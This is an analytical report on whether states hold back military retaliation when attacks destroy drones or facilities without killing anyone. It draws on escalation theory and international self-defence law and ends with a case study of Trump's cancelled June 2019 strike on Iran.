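# Casualty thresholds in retaliation after attacks on drones and technical facilities

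## What a casualty threshold is

A casualty threshold is a level of deaths among a state's own people below which its leaders hold back from military retaliation. When an attack destroys an expensive machine or building but kills nobody, the government that owned it can respond with force, choose something milder, or do nothing. If most governments have a threshold of one death, a state can lose a lot of valuable equipment without starting a war over it, and an enemy who knows this can destroy the equipment at fairly low risk.

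The problem has become more common as states send machines in place of people. About 100 countries now have access to military drones, according to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article from MIT's school of humanities and social sciences.

Governments sometimes announce a threshold, or something close to one. In May 2019 US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told Iraqi leaders that a single American death would bring a military counterattack, knowing that they would pass the message to Iran, according to Gulf News' *Pompeo warns Iran about trigger for US military action* (2019). By the end of that year, The Times of Israel's *Trump sets ‘red line’ for Iran amid mounting risks* described the killing of Americans as President Donald Trump's red line and reported experts' worry that Iran would see room for provocations beneath it. Pompeo had announced only half a threshold,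 because a promise to strike if an American dies does not commit anyone to the disputed half, which is holding back if no American dies.

### Retaliation, escalation and the ladder

Retaliation is action a state takes against an attacker in response to an attack, either to punish it or to make another attack less likely. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one party regards as crossing a significant threshold. By this definition, a state can retaliate without escalating. Germany escalated the First World War by introducing poison gas, but neither side seems to have regarded the Allies' use of gas in reply as much of a further escalation.

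These thresholds exist in people's minds, and the two sides may not share them. RAND cites NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, when planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this as a major escalation. Governments can misread a casualty threshold in the same way. An attacker who takes care to kill nobody is relying on the other government to consider that equally important.

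Strategists often rank hostile actions from mild to severe as the rungs of an escalation ladder. Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who introduced the image in 1965, drew a ladder with 44 rungs, more than half of which involved some use of nuclear weapons. The image is useful, but RAND argues that real actions do not fall into a single order. For example, it is hard to say whether bombing a city with ordinary explosives is more or less severe than using gas on a military target. RAND also objects that the ladder implies escalation is always deliberate, when states can escalate by accident.

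A crewed aircraft, unlike an uncrewed one, has people on board. Some writers prefer "manned" and "unmanned", and *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses "inhabited" for crewed aircraft. MIT SHASS reports that Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, has argued that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Shooting down a drone is a hostile act, but on this view it ranks well below shooting down a pilot.

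Drones, satellites, uranium enrichment plants and data centres are all technical assets, meaning equipment or facilities that people value for their function. Some technical assets have nobody near them, while others have a workforce. Whether an attack on an enrichment plant kills anyone may depend on the time of day.

### What counts as restraint

Arguments about restraint go wrong easily when one writer means silence and another means anything short of war. The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are:

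1. No action.
2. Protest, such as a public condemnation, a formal diplomatic note or a complaint at the United Nations.
3. Economic sanctions.
4. A cyberattack.
5. A show of force, in which a state moves ships, aircraft or troops close to the attacker without firing.
6. Air strikes or another kinetic attack, kinetic meaning that the state uses physical force such as missiles or bombs.

Restraint means stopping below the sixth step, which is military retaliation. A government that imposes harsh sanctions but goes no further has shown restraint in this sense, however it describes the sanctions.

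Five of the six steps come from a survey in which Lin-Greenberg asked US officers to choose a response to the loss of an aircraft. He left out cyberattacks, but this report adds them because the United States used one against Iran in 2019 after losing a drone. Exactly where they belong is debatable, since a cyberattack can do real damage and remain secret, while a show of force is public but does no damage, so no conclusion should depend on the order of those two steps.

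Political scientists who compare large numbers of conflicts use a coarser scale. The main collection, the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, covers cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. An attack on property counts even if it kills nobody. A University of Alabama codebook (2023) grades these events at five levels: no militarised action, threat, display of force, use of force, and war. It has no separate level for protests or sanctions. Blockades, seizures and attacks are all at the fourth level, and according to the codebook, its more detailed list of actions is not a true ranking.

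The codebook also has separate entries for the lowest and highest estimates of deaths, which are useful for comparing fatal and non-fatal attacks. But these entries cover only military battle-deaths, so they would exclude an engineer who died at a civilian facility.

The top step of the six-step scale covers everything from one bomb on an empty hangar to a month of air raids, so describing any kinetic response also requires the number of people killed. The scale also measures only intensity (vertical escalation), not the spread of a conflict to new places (horizontal escalation) or the choice of target. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015, for example, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, which was kinetic retaliation but far less serious than bombing Turkey would have been.

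Outsiders also cannot see every incident or response. Lin-Greenberg points out that a government can disavow a lost drone more easily than a dead or captive pilot. Some apparent cases of "no action" may have involved a covert reply, and some incidents have probably never become public.

### Deaths suffered and deaths inflicted

Two different death counts can restrain a leader deciding how to respond to an attack. Deaths suffered are those the attack caused on the leader's own side, and deaths inflicted are those a planned response would probably cause on the attacker's side. A casualty threshold concerns deaths suffered, but much of the commentary on drones conflates the two.

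Suppose a country called Norland keeps an unstaffed radar station on a disputed island, and its neighbour Sudland destroys the station with a missile, killing nobody. Norland's generals propose bombing the missile battery, which they expect would kill 30 Sudlanders, but the president refuses.

She might refuse because no Norlander has died, and she will not bomb anyone over a radar station. In that case it would make no difference if the generals found a way to hit the battery while it stood empty. Or she might be quite willing to bomb over a radar station, but afraid of what Sudland would do after 30 funerals. Then the empty battery would change her mind. A president who reasoned in this way might hold back even if Sudland had killed Norlanders. There is also a president who sets one number against the other and finds 30 deaths for none excessive. She is applying proportionality in its everyday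 sense, which measures a response against the harm suffered. (The law on the use of force measures it against defensive need.)

Varying the two numbers separates these presidents:

| Deaths suffered | Deaths inflicted | President who looks at deaths suffered | President who looks at deaths inflicted | President who compares the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Holds back | Strikes | Strikes |
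| 0 | 30 | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |
| 30 | 0 | Strikes | Strikes | Strikes |
| 30 | 30 | Strikes | Holds back | Strikes |

When the attack has killed nobody and the strike would kill 30, all three hold back, so observers can't tell from her refusal why she refused. The best-known real case has the same problem. When Trump called off air strikes on Iran in June 2019, the attack on the drone had killed no Americans and he expected the strikes to kill about 150 people, according to The War Zone's *Here’s Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* (2019).

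The informative cases are those in which the presidents would act differently. If a state has lost no one and does not strike, even though it could do so without killing anyone, the likelier explanation is that it has suffered no deaths. If it has lost many people and still avoids a strike that would kill many, it is probably holding back because of the deaths it would inflict, although fear of a stronger enemy could also explain its restraint.

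Leaders can also care about both counts at once. In wargames that Lin-Greenberg ran with people who had military experience, some participants who had lost a drone worried about killing people on the other side. Teams that had lost a crew did order strikes, but they also chose targets to limit enemy deaths.

### Three versions of the claim

Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory* says that going to war to avenge a person is very different from going to war to avenge lost equipment. Most people would agree, but this basic intuition can be turned into at least three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

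The strongest claim is that the threshold is strict, meaning that states never respond with military force to an attack that kills nobody. This claim is also the easiest to refute, because one clear case of a state bombing another over an attack that destroyed property but killed nobody would disprove it. To show only that states rarely do this, one would have to count all the attacks without deaths, including those that drew no response and little press coverage.

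The more modest claim is that the effect is graded, with fewer deaths bringing a milder response. This does not require a special change between zero deaths and one, but the response must keep getting harsher as deaths rise, so that 30 deaths bring a stronger reaction than three. If governments reacted in much the same way to three deaths and to 30, but quite differently to none, that would look more like a threshold.

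The remaining possibility is a crew effect, in which retaliation depends on whether people were on board, even if they survive. Much of the literature is framed this way, though not explicitly. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* examines whether the threshold for escalation is higher after an attack on an unmanned system than on a manned one. Lin-Greenberg's own theory of remote-controlled restraint holds that the loss of a drone provokes milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. His reasons have a lot to do with death and the anger it causes, but he is comparing two kinds of aircraft.

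The three claims come apart over a crewed aircraft whose crew survives:

| Loss | Strict threshold | Graded effect | Crew effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, nobody dies | No military response | Mild response | Mild response |
| Crewed aircraft, everyone survives | No military response | As mild as for the drone | Harsher than for the drone |
| Crewed aircraft, three die | Military response possible | Harsher | No harsher than if everyone had survived |
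| Crewed aircraft, 30 die | Military response possible | Harsher still | No harsher than if everyone had survived |

The last column describes a crew effect acting alone. In practice, a graded effect could easily operate alongside it, so that governments react to the presence of a crew and react more strongly if the crew dies.

Comparing drones with crewed aircraft in general doesn't show whether support for retaliation depends on the presence of a crew or on a death. In a 2016 survey experiment, CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, some Americans were told that a rival had shot down their country's drone and others that it had shot down a manned aircraft. They were then asked whether to shoot down the next military plane the rival sent. Support was 23 percent after the drone and 64 percent after the manned aircraft. The experiment didn't specify what had happened to the crew,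 and many respondents presumably imagined a dead pilot, so the result fits both explanations equally well.

Lin-Greenberg's survey of officers varied whether the pilot died, was captured or came home. The officers wanted a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived. This is decent evidence that having a crew aboard matters even if nobody dies, at least to officers answering a survey.

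The reason is less clear. Firing at a cockpit shows a willingness to kill, and the pilot may survive only by luck. Crewed aircraft also tend to cost more. Lin-Greenberg gives $17 million for a crewed MC-12 surveillance plane and just over $4 million for a comparable Predator drone.

In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and the resulting crisis wrecked a summit between the two countries. MIT SHASS reports that Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone, because nobody would have been in prison. He may well be right, but the United States, which had lost the plane, did not attack anyone over it. The episode is good evidence that a living crew can make an incident impossible to ignore, but much weaker evidence that it makes the country that lost the aircraft retaliate.

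## Why deaths might change the response: theory and law

Retaliation cannot bring back a lost drone or a dead pilot, so it makes sense as policy only if it affects what happens next. Political scientists call this the instrumental argument, and it is the main support for Lin-Greenberg's theory of remote-controlled restraint. Other arguments concern anger, domestic politics and secrecy, and international law limits when a state may respond with force. Few of these arguments require a death rather than some other serious loss.

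### Retaliation as prevention

In Lin-Greenberg's instrumental argument, a state that has suffered one attack expects another, so it may strike back to destroy the weapons that hit it or to show the attacker that a repeat would be painful. It may also retaliate to protect its reputation, since other governments may take silence as a sign that they can coerce it in the next crisis. But a strike may bring a counter-strike, and a harder strike increases that danger. After a trivial loss, a government has little future harm to prevent and little reason to run the risk. Larger losses make a stronger response seem worthwhile.

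On this reasoning, a death matters because it is a heavy loss, but so is losing a country's only early-warning radar. The argument therefore supports the graded version of the claim, in which lives are one kind of loss among several. It does not imply that deaths are necessary for retaliation, or that the response changes suddenly between zero deaths and one.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who helped found deterrence theory, thought a reprisal should be proportionate to the offence and plainly connected to it. Lin-Greenberg's doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), describes this as replying in the same "currency". When American U-2 spy planes kept entering Soviet airspace, for example, Nikita Khrushchev threatened to hit the bases in Norway and Pakistan that the planes used.

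To match the loss of a drone, a government would shoot down one of the attacker's drones. If none is within reach, the obvious target may be the missile battery that fired, but the battery has a crew, so hitting it would kill soldiers in response to the loss of a machine. A government that follows Schelling's advice may choose something milder than a strike simply because it has no comparable target.

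Schelling did not think a fitting reprisal required a death, though. In August 1964 the United States bombed North Vietnamese naval bases after reported attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, although the attacks had killed no Americans. According to *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), an essay on former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg's website, Schelling was unusually enthusiastic about the raids.

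His work on limited war offers a better reason to expect a sudden change at the first death. He argued that enemies who cannot negotiate openly still manage to keep wars within limits, but that both sides must be able to recognise those limits without discussing them. In the Second World War the main European enemies kept gas off the battlefield. The rule "no gas" needed no explanation, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In the Korean War the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, was a similar limit on American bombing.

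Richard Smoke, in an early study of escalation from 1977, also thought that escalation involves crossing limits that stand out to both sides. Lin-Greenberg borrows his idea of a "saliency criterion", a threshold that an attack must reach before it warrants an escalatory response, and suggests that attacks on drones may not reach it.

Zero deaths would make a good tacit limit of this kind. A limit of ten deaths or $50 million of damage would not work, because the eleventh death looks much like the tenth and the two sides would not agree on the value of the damage. But many other limits stand out as clearly as zero deaths, such as a border, the presence of a crew, or the difference between a military and a civilian target. Schelling's reasoning explains how zero deaths could become the limit, but it isn't evidence that governments have adopted it. If they have, a few forceful replies to attacks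 on machines could undo it.

### Anger and public opinion

Deaths can also prompt retaliation by making people angry, so that they want to punish whoever is responsible. Angry people also accept more risk, according to psychological experiments that Lin-Greenberg cites, so an angry cabinet may worry less about a counter-strike. Military men he interviewed for his dissertation thought the difference between losing people and losing equipment was obvious. A retired Chinese officer told him that "losing a machine is not the same as losing a life", and a US Air Force planner described the emotional reaction when pilots are on the ground "screaming in pain".

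Lin-Greenberg also draws on prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger gambles when they face a loss than when they stand to gain. The theory is less useful for explaining why deaths might change the response, because the destruction of an expensive machine is also a loss.

Humiliation also makes people angry, and it does not depend on anyone dying. President Lyndon Johnson described the reported attacks in the Gulf of Tonkin as an attack on American honour. A missile strike on an empty parliament might well anger a country more than the death of one soldier at a remote outpost. If anger sets the threshold, it is probably a blurry one that most deadly attacks cross, along with some attacks that kill no one.

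Leaders also have to answer to people at home. Lin-Greenberg expects the public to demand a stronger response after a serious loss, and expects politicians to fear looking weak if they refuse. Autocrats have a similar problem with the smaller group that keeps them in power. But the best-known research on casualties and public opinion doesn't quite support this. In 1973, the political scientist John Mueller reported that American support for the Korean and Vietnam wars fell as American casualties rose. Support dropped by about the same amount each time the total grew tenfold, so early casualties had the largest effect.

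Mueller measured people's willingness to continue a war, not their desire to avenge an attack. His finding concerns the further deaths a state's own side would suffer if it responded, which are separate from the deaths it has already suffered and those it inflicts. A leader who fears those further deaths has a reason to avoid retaliation whether the original attack killed nobody or 30 people. Domestic politics would produce a casualty threshold only if the deaths already suffered increased the political damage from doing nothing by enough to outweigh the fear of losing more people.

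Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler disagreed with Mueller about what matters most to the public, arguing in 2009 that Americans will tolerate casualties if they expect the operation to succeed. If so, voters might support a quick, safe strike in retaliation for a wrecked building but oppose one with no hope of success, even if a crew had been killed. Like Mueller, the three mainly studied wars already under way, so their work is only indirect evidence of how the public would react in the days after a single attack.

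### Losses a government can deny

Austin Carson, another political scientist, argued in 2018 that rival states often keep their clashes secret to stop them from escalating. If the public does not know about a loss, it will not demand revenge, and the government can let the matter drop without appearing weak.

Lin-Greenberg applies this to drones. When a drone is lost, there is no missing pilot whose family asks questions or whom the enemy can put on trial. Lin-Greenberg recounts that during the Cold War the United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones it lost over communist countries, even after those countries had paraded the wreckage through their capitals. So the secrecy apparently did not have to be complete, and a denial that few people believe may still let both governments drop the matter.

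Governments have sometimes kept deaths quiet too. In the Korean War, one of the cases Carson examines, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and Washington said nothing although men were dying on both sides. Conversely, a government can't hide a burning refinery from the people who live next to it. Secrecy is therefore a good explanation for silence after a small aircraft disappears in a remote place, but not for restraint after a televised attack.

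### Troops as tripwires

If deaths compel a government to respond, it can use this by posting its own people where an enemy would have to kill them. During the Cold War the United States kept about 7,000 troops in West Berlin, which was surrounded by East Germany, though they were far too few to stop the Soviet army. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling asked what they could do and answered: "Bluntly, they can die." He meant that they would die in a way that forced Washington to respond. Strategists call such a force a tripwire.

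The American divisions elsewhere in western Europe had a similar purpose. *Credible commitments*, a text hosted by the University of California, San Diego, also describes a second role for them as "plate glass". Soviet forces could not have slipped past them and would have had to attack in large numbers, making the invasion unmistakable.

Schelling argued that when neither side wants a war, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent to take the step that would start one. The opponent then has the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision, a phrase Schelling borrowed from accident law. One of his examples was Gandhi, whose followers stopped trains by lying on the tracks, so that only the driver could prevent bloodshed.

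When a garrison is in the way, the attacker has the last clear chance to avoid deaths, because it must decide whether to kill the soldiers. An attacker can destroy an unstaffed radar station without making that decision, and the station's owner must then decide whether to be the first to kill someone.

Schelling also warned that an enemy will expect a government to use any loophole in its commitments. Western governments had a commitment to West Berlin that was hard to escape, but their commitment to the city as a whole was vague, so when the Berlin Wall went up they could interpret their obligation as not requiring force. A government that has lost only equipment usually has a similar loophole.

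The tripwire idea, unlike the instrumental argument, depends on deaths, but it is weak evidence for a threshold of one death. Schelling was thinking of thousands of soldiers in West Berlin, and of the pride and reputation of the government that had sent them. The Soviet Union never attacked the city, so nobody knows whether their deaths would have had the effect he expected.

### The case for answering attacks on machines

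If states don't retaliate for attacks on machines, their enemies will presumably notice. Lin-Greenberg calls the expected result "amplified aggression". A state that expects a mild reply can shoot down drones it would have left alone if they had carried pilots. This removes a nuisance, shows the state's displeasure and may give it wreckage to study or bargain with.

He still thinks drones help control escalation, since each incident is less likely to grow into something worse. That may be right, but the overall effect depends on how many extra incidents there are. If restraint after the first attack leads to ten more, the drone's owner may eventually use force to stop them.

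Schelling thought a country's reputation for action was one of the few things worth fighting over, though not on every occasion. On this view, a cheap drone could be worth fighting over because of what other governments would conclude if its owner did nothing.

Threatening a huge response to small losses works only if the enemy believes the threat. Schelling pointed out that the United States could deter almost anything if it could convince Moscow that it would start a general war over every minor infraction. But Soviet leaders would expect the Americans to reconsider when the time came. An enemy would have the same reason to doubt a threat to go to war over a drone.

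Material losses can also add up. A state with 200 surveillance drones can absorb the loss of three, but a state with four would lose most of its drone surveillance. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks could bring harsher replies once they seriously weaken a state's ability to operate, probably sooner for states with small fleets. He still expects less escalation than after repeated losses of crewed aircraft, because no crew members die when drones are lost.

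Some attacks would be crippling on their own. A drone is part of a network that includes command facilities, communications links and centres where analysts study its pictures. Lin-Greenberg notes that the owner may see a strike on one of these as much more serious than the attacker intended.

The most dangerous examples are satellites and command centres that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A government that suddenly lost them might think a nuclear first strike had begun and respond accordingly, even if nobody had died. A strict casualty threshold looks least plausible here, because a government that waited for deaths might lose its ability to respond at all.

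### The law of self-defence

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Neither article mentions deaths. Because "force" and "armed attack" are different terms, a state can suffer an unlawful use of force that is too minor to count as an armed attack, in which case it has no right to use force in self-defence.

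The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, confirmed this in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States for supporting the contra rebels and attacking Nicaraguan targets. The court held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that the "scale and effects" of an operation help to decide whether it is grave enough. It introduced this test when discussing armed bands that a state sends across a border, whose raids might amount to an armed attack or to "a mere frontier incident". It set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

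Effects include destruction as well as deaths. When the Court listed the American actions that broke the ban on force, it named laying mines and attacking ports, oil installations and a naval base, but did not mention deaths. These findings concerned the use of force, not the graver category of armed attack. The United States has long rejected this distinction and maintains that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

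A later case dealt more closely with what a state may do after losing equipment. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later, US forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. They attacked more platforms in April 1988, after a mine damaged the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* and injured ten sailors. The United States claimed self-defence both times, and Iran took it to court.

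The International Court of Justice (2003) rejected both claims in its *Oil Platforms* judgment, in large part because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible. It called the main evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It also decided that the *Sea Isle City* incident and several others, even taken together and even if Iran had carried them out, did not amount to an armed attack on the United States, partly because nobody had shown that the mines were meant for American ships in particular.

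Another reason was that one of the damaged tankers was American-owned but did not fly the American flag, so the Court did not treat hitting it as in itself an attack on the United States. The same problem would probably arise with a company's property on land in a foreign country, where the host state has the clearer claim to be the victim.

But the Court did not rule out that "the mining of a single military vessel might be sufficient" to justify self-defence. Nobody had died on the *Samuel B. Roberts*, so the judges evidently did not regard a death as a precondition. It is uncertain how far this extends to drones, because a warship, unlike a drone, has a crew, and a mine that hits it endangers many people even if it kills nobody.

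According to *The Oil Platforms Case*, a legal commentary, the Court should not have dealt with the case as it did, and its treatment of the law of self-defence was inadequate.

### What proportionality compares

Even after an armed attack, a response must be necessary and proportionate. In law, proportionality depends on what defence requires, not only on the harm suffered. The force must be for defence, and the International Court of Justice quoted a UN declaration that states must refrain from reprisals involving force. A reprisal of the kind Schelling recommended could be illegal even if it matched the offence exactly.

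The two senses can lead to different conclusions. Take Norland, the imaginary country whose radar station Sudland destroyed without killing anyone. Suppose the attack was grave enough to count as an armed attack, Sudland is about to fire on a second station, and Norland can prevent this only by bombing the missile battery. The strike could be lawful even though it would kill 30 Sudlanders. Now suppose instead that Sudland's attack killed 30 Norlanders but the danger has clearly passed. Bombing the battery in retaliation would be an unlawful reprisal, even though it would kill the same number of people.

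In both cases the United States failed to establish that there had been an armed attack, which was enough to defeat its claim of self-defence, but the Court also found its actions unnecessary. In the Nicaraguan case, the United States said it was helping to defend El Salvador from rebels whom Nicaragua had armed, but the Court noted that it had acted months after El Salvador's government had beaten back the rebels' main offensive. In the Iranian case, the Court pointed out that the United States had complained to Iran many times about mines and attacks on shipping, but apparently never about military activity on the platforms. The United States had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity", without identifying it beforehand as a suitable military target.

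The number of deaths still has some influence on what counts as proportionate. The American operation of April 1988, which also destroyed two Iranian frigates, was a response to the mining of one warship. The ship was severely damaged but did not sink, and the mining was "without loss of life". The Court compared the harm on each side and found the operation disproportionate. Yet it also said that the smaller American attack of October 1987 might have been proportionate if it had been a necessary response to an Iranian armed attack. The American attack followed a missile strike on the *Sea Isle City*, which had also killed nobody. The absence of deaths therefore seems to reduce the amount of force a state can justify, but not to rule out force altogether.

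## The United States and Iran, June 2019

In the early hours of 20 June 2019, an Iranian missile destroyed an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States prepared to bomb Iran that evening, but Trump cancelled the attack. It is the best-known case of a leader weighing the loss of a machine against the deaths that retaliation would cause. The people involved have given conflicting accounts of his reasons, including how much the expected deaths of 150 Iranians influenced him.

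Relations had worsened since Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal and restored sanctions on Iran. In early May 2019 his national security adviser, John Bolton, announced that an aircraft carrier and bombers were heading to the region. A chronology from the U.S. Institute of Peace (2019) lists two attacks on American drones earlier in June. On 6 June Houthi rebels in Yemen, with Iran's support, shot down an MQ-9 Reaper. A week later Iran fired at another Reaper, which was watching a damaged tanker, but failed to bring the drone down. Washington blamed Iran for the attacks on that tanker and a second one, but Iran denied responsibility. Trump had resisted a military response to any of these attacks.

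### The shootdown and the disputed airspace

The aircraft was an RQ-4A Global Hawk, an unarmed Navy drone used to monitor large areas of sea and coast from high altitude. According to Iran Times (2022), it cost about $200 million, more than ten times the price Lin-Greenberg gives for a crewed MC-12 surveillance plane. A low price therefore can't explain the mild American response.

The two governments disagree about where the drone was. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations wrote in a letter that day that the drone took off at 00:14 local time, flew through the strait with its identification equipment off, and entered Iranian airspace on the way back despite repeated radio warnings. The missile hit it at 04:05. The ambassador claimed self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The U.S. Institute of Peace (2019) reproduces his letter in a companion collection of Iranian statements.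 An American general put the drone about 34 km from the nearest Iranian land, well beyond the 12 nautical miles (about 22 km) that a country can claim as territorial waters.

The evidence favours the American account of where the drone was shot down. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, published coordinates inside Iranian airspace, then a map with different ones, according to Roque's *US confirms Poseidon was close to Global Hawk downed by Iran*. The War Zone judged that the Pentagon's images supported the American position, while Iran displayed wreckage without proof of where it had found it. If Iran was right, the United States had suffered no armed attack and had no claim to self-defence. But Trump's decision depended on what he believed, and he told reporters that the drone had been "in international waters, clearly", according to Iran Watch's *Remarks by President Trump and Prime Minister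 Trudeau of Canada* (2019).

### The day in Washington

The missile hit when it was still Wednesday evening in Washington. The New York Times' *Urged to Launch an Attack, Trump Listened to the Skeptics* (2019) reconstructed most of the following day. Besides Bolton and Pompeo, the main officials were acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan; Army secretary Mark Esper, who was about to replace him; and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

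| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 7:35 p.m. | The missile hits the drone. |
| 20 June, 7 a.m. | The five officials meet for breakfast and, by one official's account, agree on a military response to recommend. |
| 11 a.m. | They brief Trump on options for a strike. One official recalls that they discussed likely casualties. |
| About midday | Trump tells reporters that the shootdown may have been a mistake by someone "loose and stupid". |
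| 3 p.m. | Trump meets congressional leaders, some of whom leave expecting a strike. |
| 6 p.m. | Shanahan, Dunford and others hold a tense meeting at the Pentagon. |
| 7 p.m. | Senior officials hear that the strike is on, for between 9 and 10 p.m., just before dawn in Iran. |
| By about 8 p.m. | Trump calls it off. |

The United States planned to strike three sites that held radars and missile batteries. Officials had drawn up at least a dozen options after the tanker attacks earlier that month, then narrowed the list. The War Zone reported that a Pentagon official had told Newsweek that one target was a Russian-made S-125 missile site, which the United States believed had fired at the drone. Iran said it had used a different system, an Iranian-made launcher that moves by road. If that was true, the strike might have killed the crew of a battery that had not fired.

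Trump wrote on Twitter the next morning that he had asked how many people would die, that a general had answered 150, and that he had stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand because it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". But he dated the shootdown to Monday, when it had happened on Thursday, and by The New York Times' timings he cancelled the strike about an hour or more before it was due. A senior official said that planes were already in the air, but Trump told NBC that they were not and that he had never given final approval.

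### The estimate of 150 deaths

An administration official told The New York Times that the casualty estimate came from Pentagon lawyers, not from a general. The lawyers had been drafting worst-case scenarios and had not allowed for the time of day, although fewer people would probably be at the sites before dawn. They sent the estimate to the White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, without clearing it with Shanahan or Dunford, and White House lawyers passed it to Trump.

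The real expectation may therefore have been well below 150. It is also unclear whether that number included the wounded. *'I Stopped It'* (Olorunnipa, Dawsey and colleagues, 2019) reported up to 150 "casualties", a word that in military usage includes the wounded, whereas Trump spoke of 150 dead. By contrast, *Trump says he stopped Iran strike with just 10 minutes to spare* (Margolin, Santucci and Faulders, 2019) reported that officials feared hundreds of civilian casualties, although nothing suggests that the targets themselves were civilian.

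The timing matters more for working out why Trump changed his mind, because the casualty estimate could easily have been the cause if he first heard it in the evening. Olorunnipa and colleagues reported, however, that officials had already briefed him in detail that day, including on the estimate of up to 150, and that he was asking again. NPR editor Ron Elving also doubted Trump's version, according to MPR News' *Bolton defends Trump's canceled Iran strike*. He thought Trump had probably heard about casualties much earlier, decided to go ahead, and then had second thoughts.

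Esper's memoir, as summarised by Iran Times, gives a version between these two. The Pentagon offered several options and noted which would probably cause Iranian casualties. Trump approved the one likely to do the most damage and kill the most people, then cancelled it hours later after hearing that it might kill up to 150. He may have had only a vague idea of the casualties in the morning and learned the number in the evening. If he knew the number all along, he must have changed his mind for another reason, perhaps only because the strike was now imminent.

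### Which death count mattered

The attack had killed nobody, and the retaliation would have killed many people. Trump could have cancelled it for either reason, but his words and actions that day help to narrow this down.

At about midday, beside Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, Trump told reporters that it "would have made a big, big difference" if there had been a man or woman in the drone. The next day he told NBC that "the unmanned is a very big factor", according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *Interview with Chuck Todd of NBC News* (2019). But the strike was still planned about seven hours after his midday remarks, when he already knew that no American had died. This suggests that he did not treat American deaths as a necessary condition for using force, even though his remarks sound like a casualty threshold.

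Esper's account makes a strict casualty threshold even less likely. He remembered Trump fixating on the price of the drone and wanting to hit something worth more, "like an accountant keeping the books". If Trump reasoned this way, he was willing to bomb Iran over the loss of a machine. His claim that he never gave final approval weakens this point, since he may have let the preparations continue while he decided. But Esper and Bolton both say he approved the strike.

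Trump also does not seem to have cared only about the number of Iranian dead. If he had, he would have cancelled the same strike even after the loss of a crew, but he told NBC that Iran would have been "hit very hard" if there had been a person in the plane. Such statements are easy for politicians to make, but in December 2019, after a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq, Trump approved air strikes on the militia that had fired it. Esper wrote that "with an American killed, we had to respond".

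The best explanation is that Trump compared the two numbers. He said so in his tweets and to NBC, and Vice President Mike Pence repeated it two days later. Jack Keane, a retired general close to the White House, also told The New York Times that the comparison between shooting down a drone and killing people had been decisive.

Unlike the others, Bolton had no reason to make Trump look humane. He called the cancellation the most irrational thing he had ever seen a president do, and said it was a turning point in his thoughts of resigning. But Carden (2020), in *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*, quotes a passage from Bolton's memoir in which Trump objects that there would be "too many body bags" and says, more than once, that the strike is "not proportionate". If Trump gave this reason in private to an adviser who was trying to change his mind, he probably didn't invent it for the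 public.

On this reading, Trump cancelled the strike because the estimated 150 deaths seemed excessive when no Americans had died. Trump's stated reason would still have allowed a strike on empty buildings, whereas a casualty threshold would have ruled out any use of force unless Americans had been killed.

As with Norland's empty battery, Trump's decision on a strike that he expected to kill nobody would have shown which rule he was following. Refusing such a strike would have suggested a threshold, or a wish to avoid war almost regardless of the consequences.

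Trump may have had something close to a choice between strikes that would cause casualties and strikes that would not. The Pentagon had marked the options that would probably cause casualties, which implies that others would not. Esper was aghast that Trump dropped retaliation entirely when he could have chosen a less violent option. This is the best evidence in the case for a real casualty threshold, but it isn't strong. Trump decided quickly, without consulting the Pentagon or the State Department, and a less violent strike might still have killed several people. He also tweeted on 22 June that he had only stopped the strike "from going forward at this time".

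A warning to Iran could have had a similar effect by giving the crews time to leave. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Orders, Calls Off Retaliatory Strike on Iran* cites a Reuters report that Trump sent a warning through Oman on Thursday night. The White House called the report a lie, and Iranian state media also denied it.

### Other reasons to hold back

Trump had several reasons to avoid a war with Iran, regardless of the casualty estimate. He had campaigned against "endless wars", and said so again on the day of the shootdown. Dunford warned that a strike could endanger American forces and allies in the region, according to several military officials. Pompeo supported a limited strike but stressed that sanctions were already cutting Iran's oil revenue, and some aides wondered whether bombing would undermine a policy that was working. *'How Many People Will Be Killed?'* (Lemire, Mascaro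 and Riechmann, 2019) reports that Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told Trump at the afternoon meeting that he could "bumble" into war.

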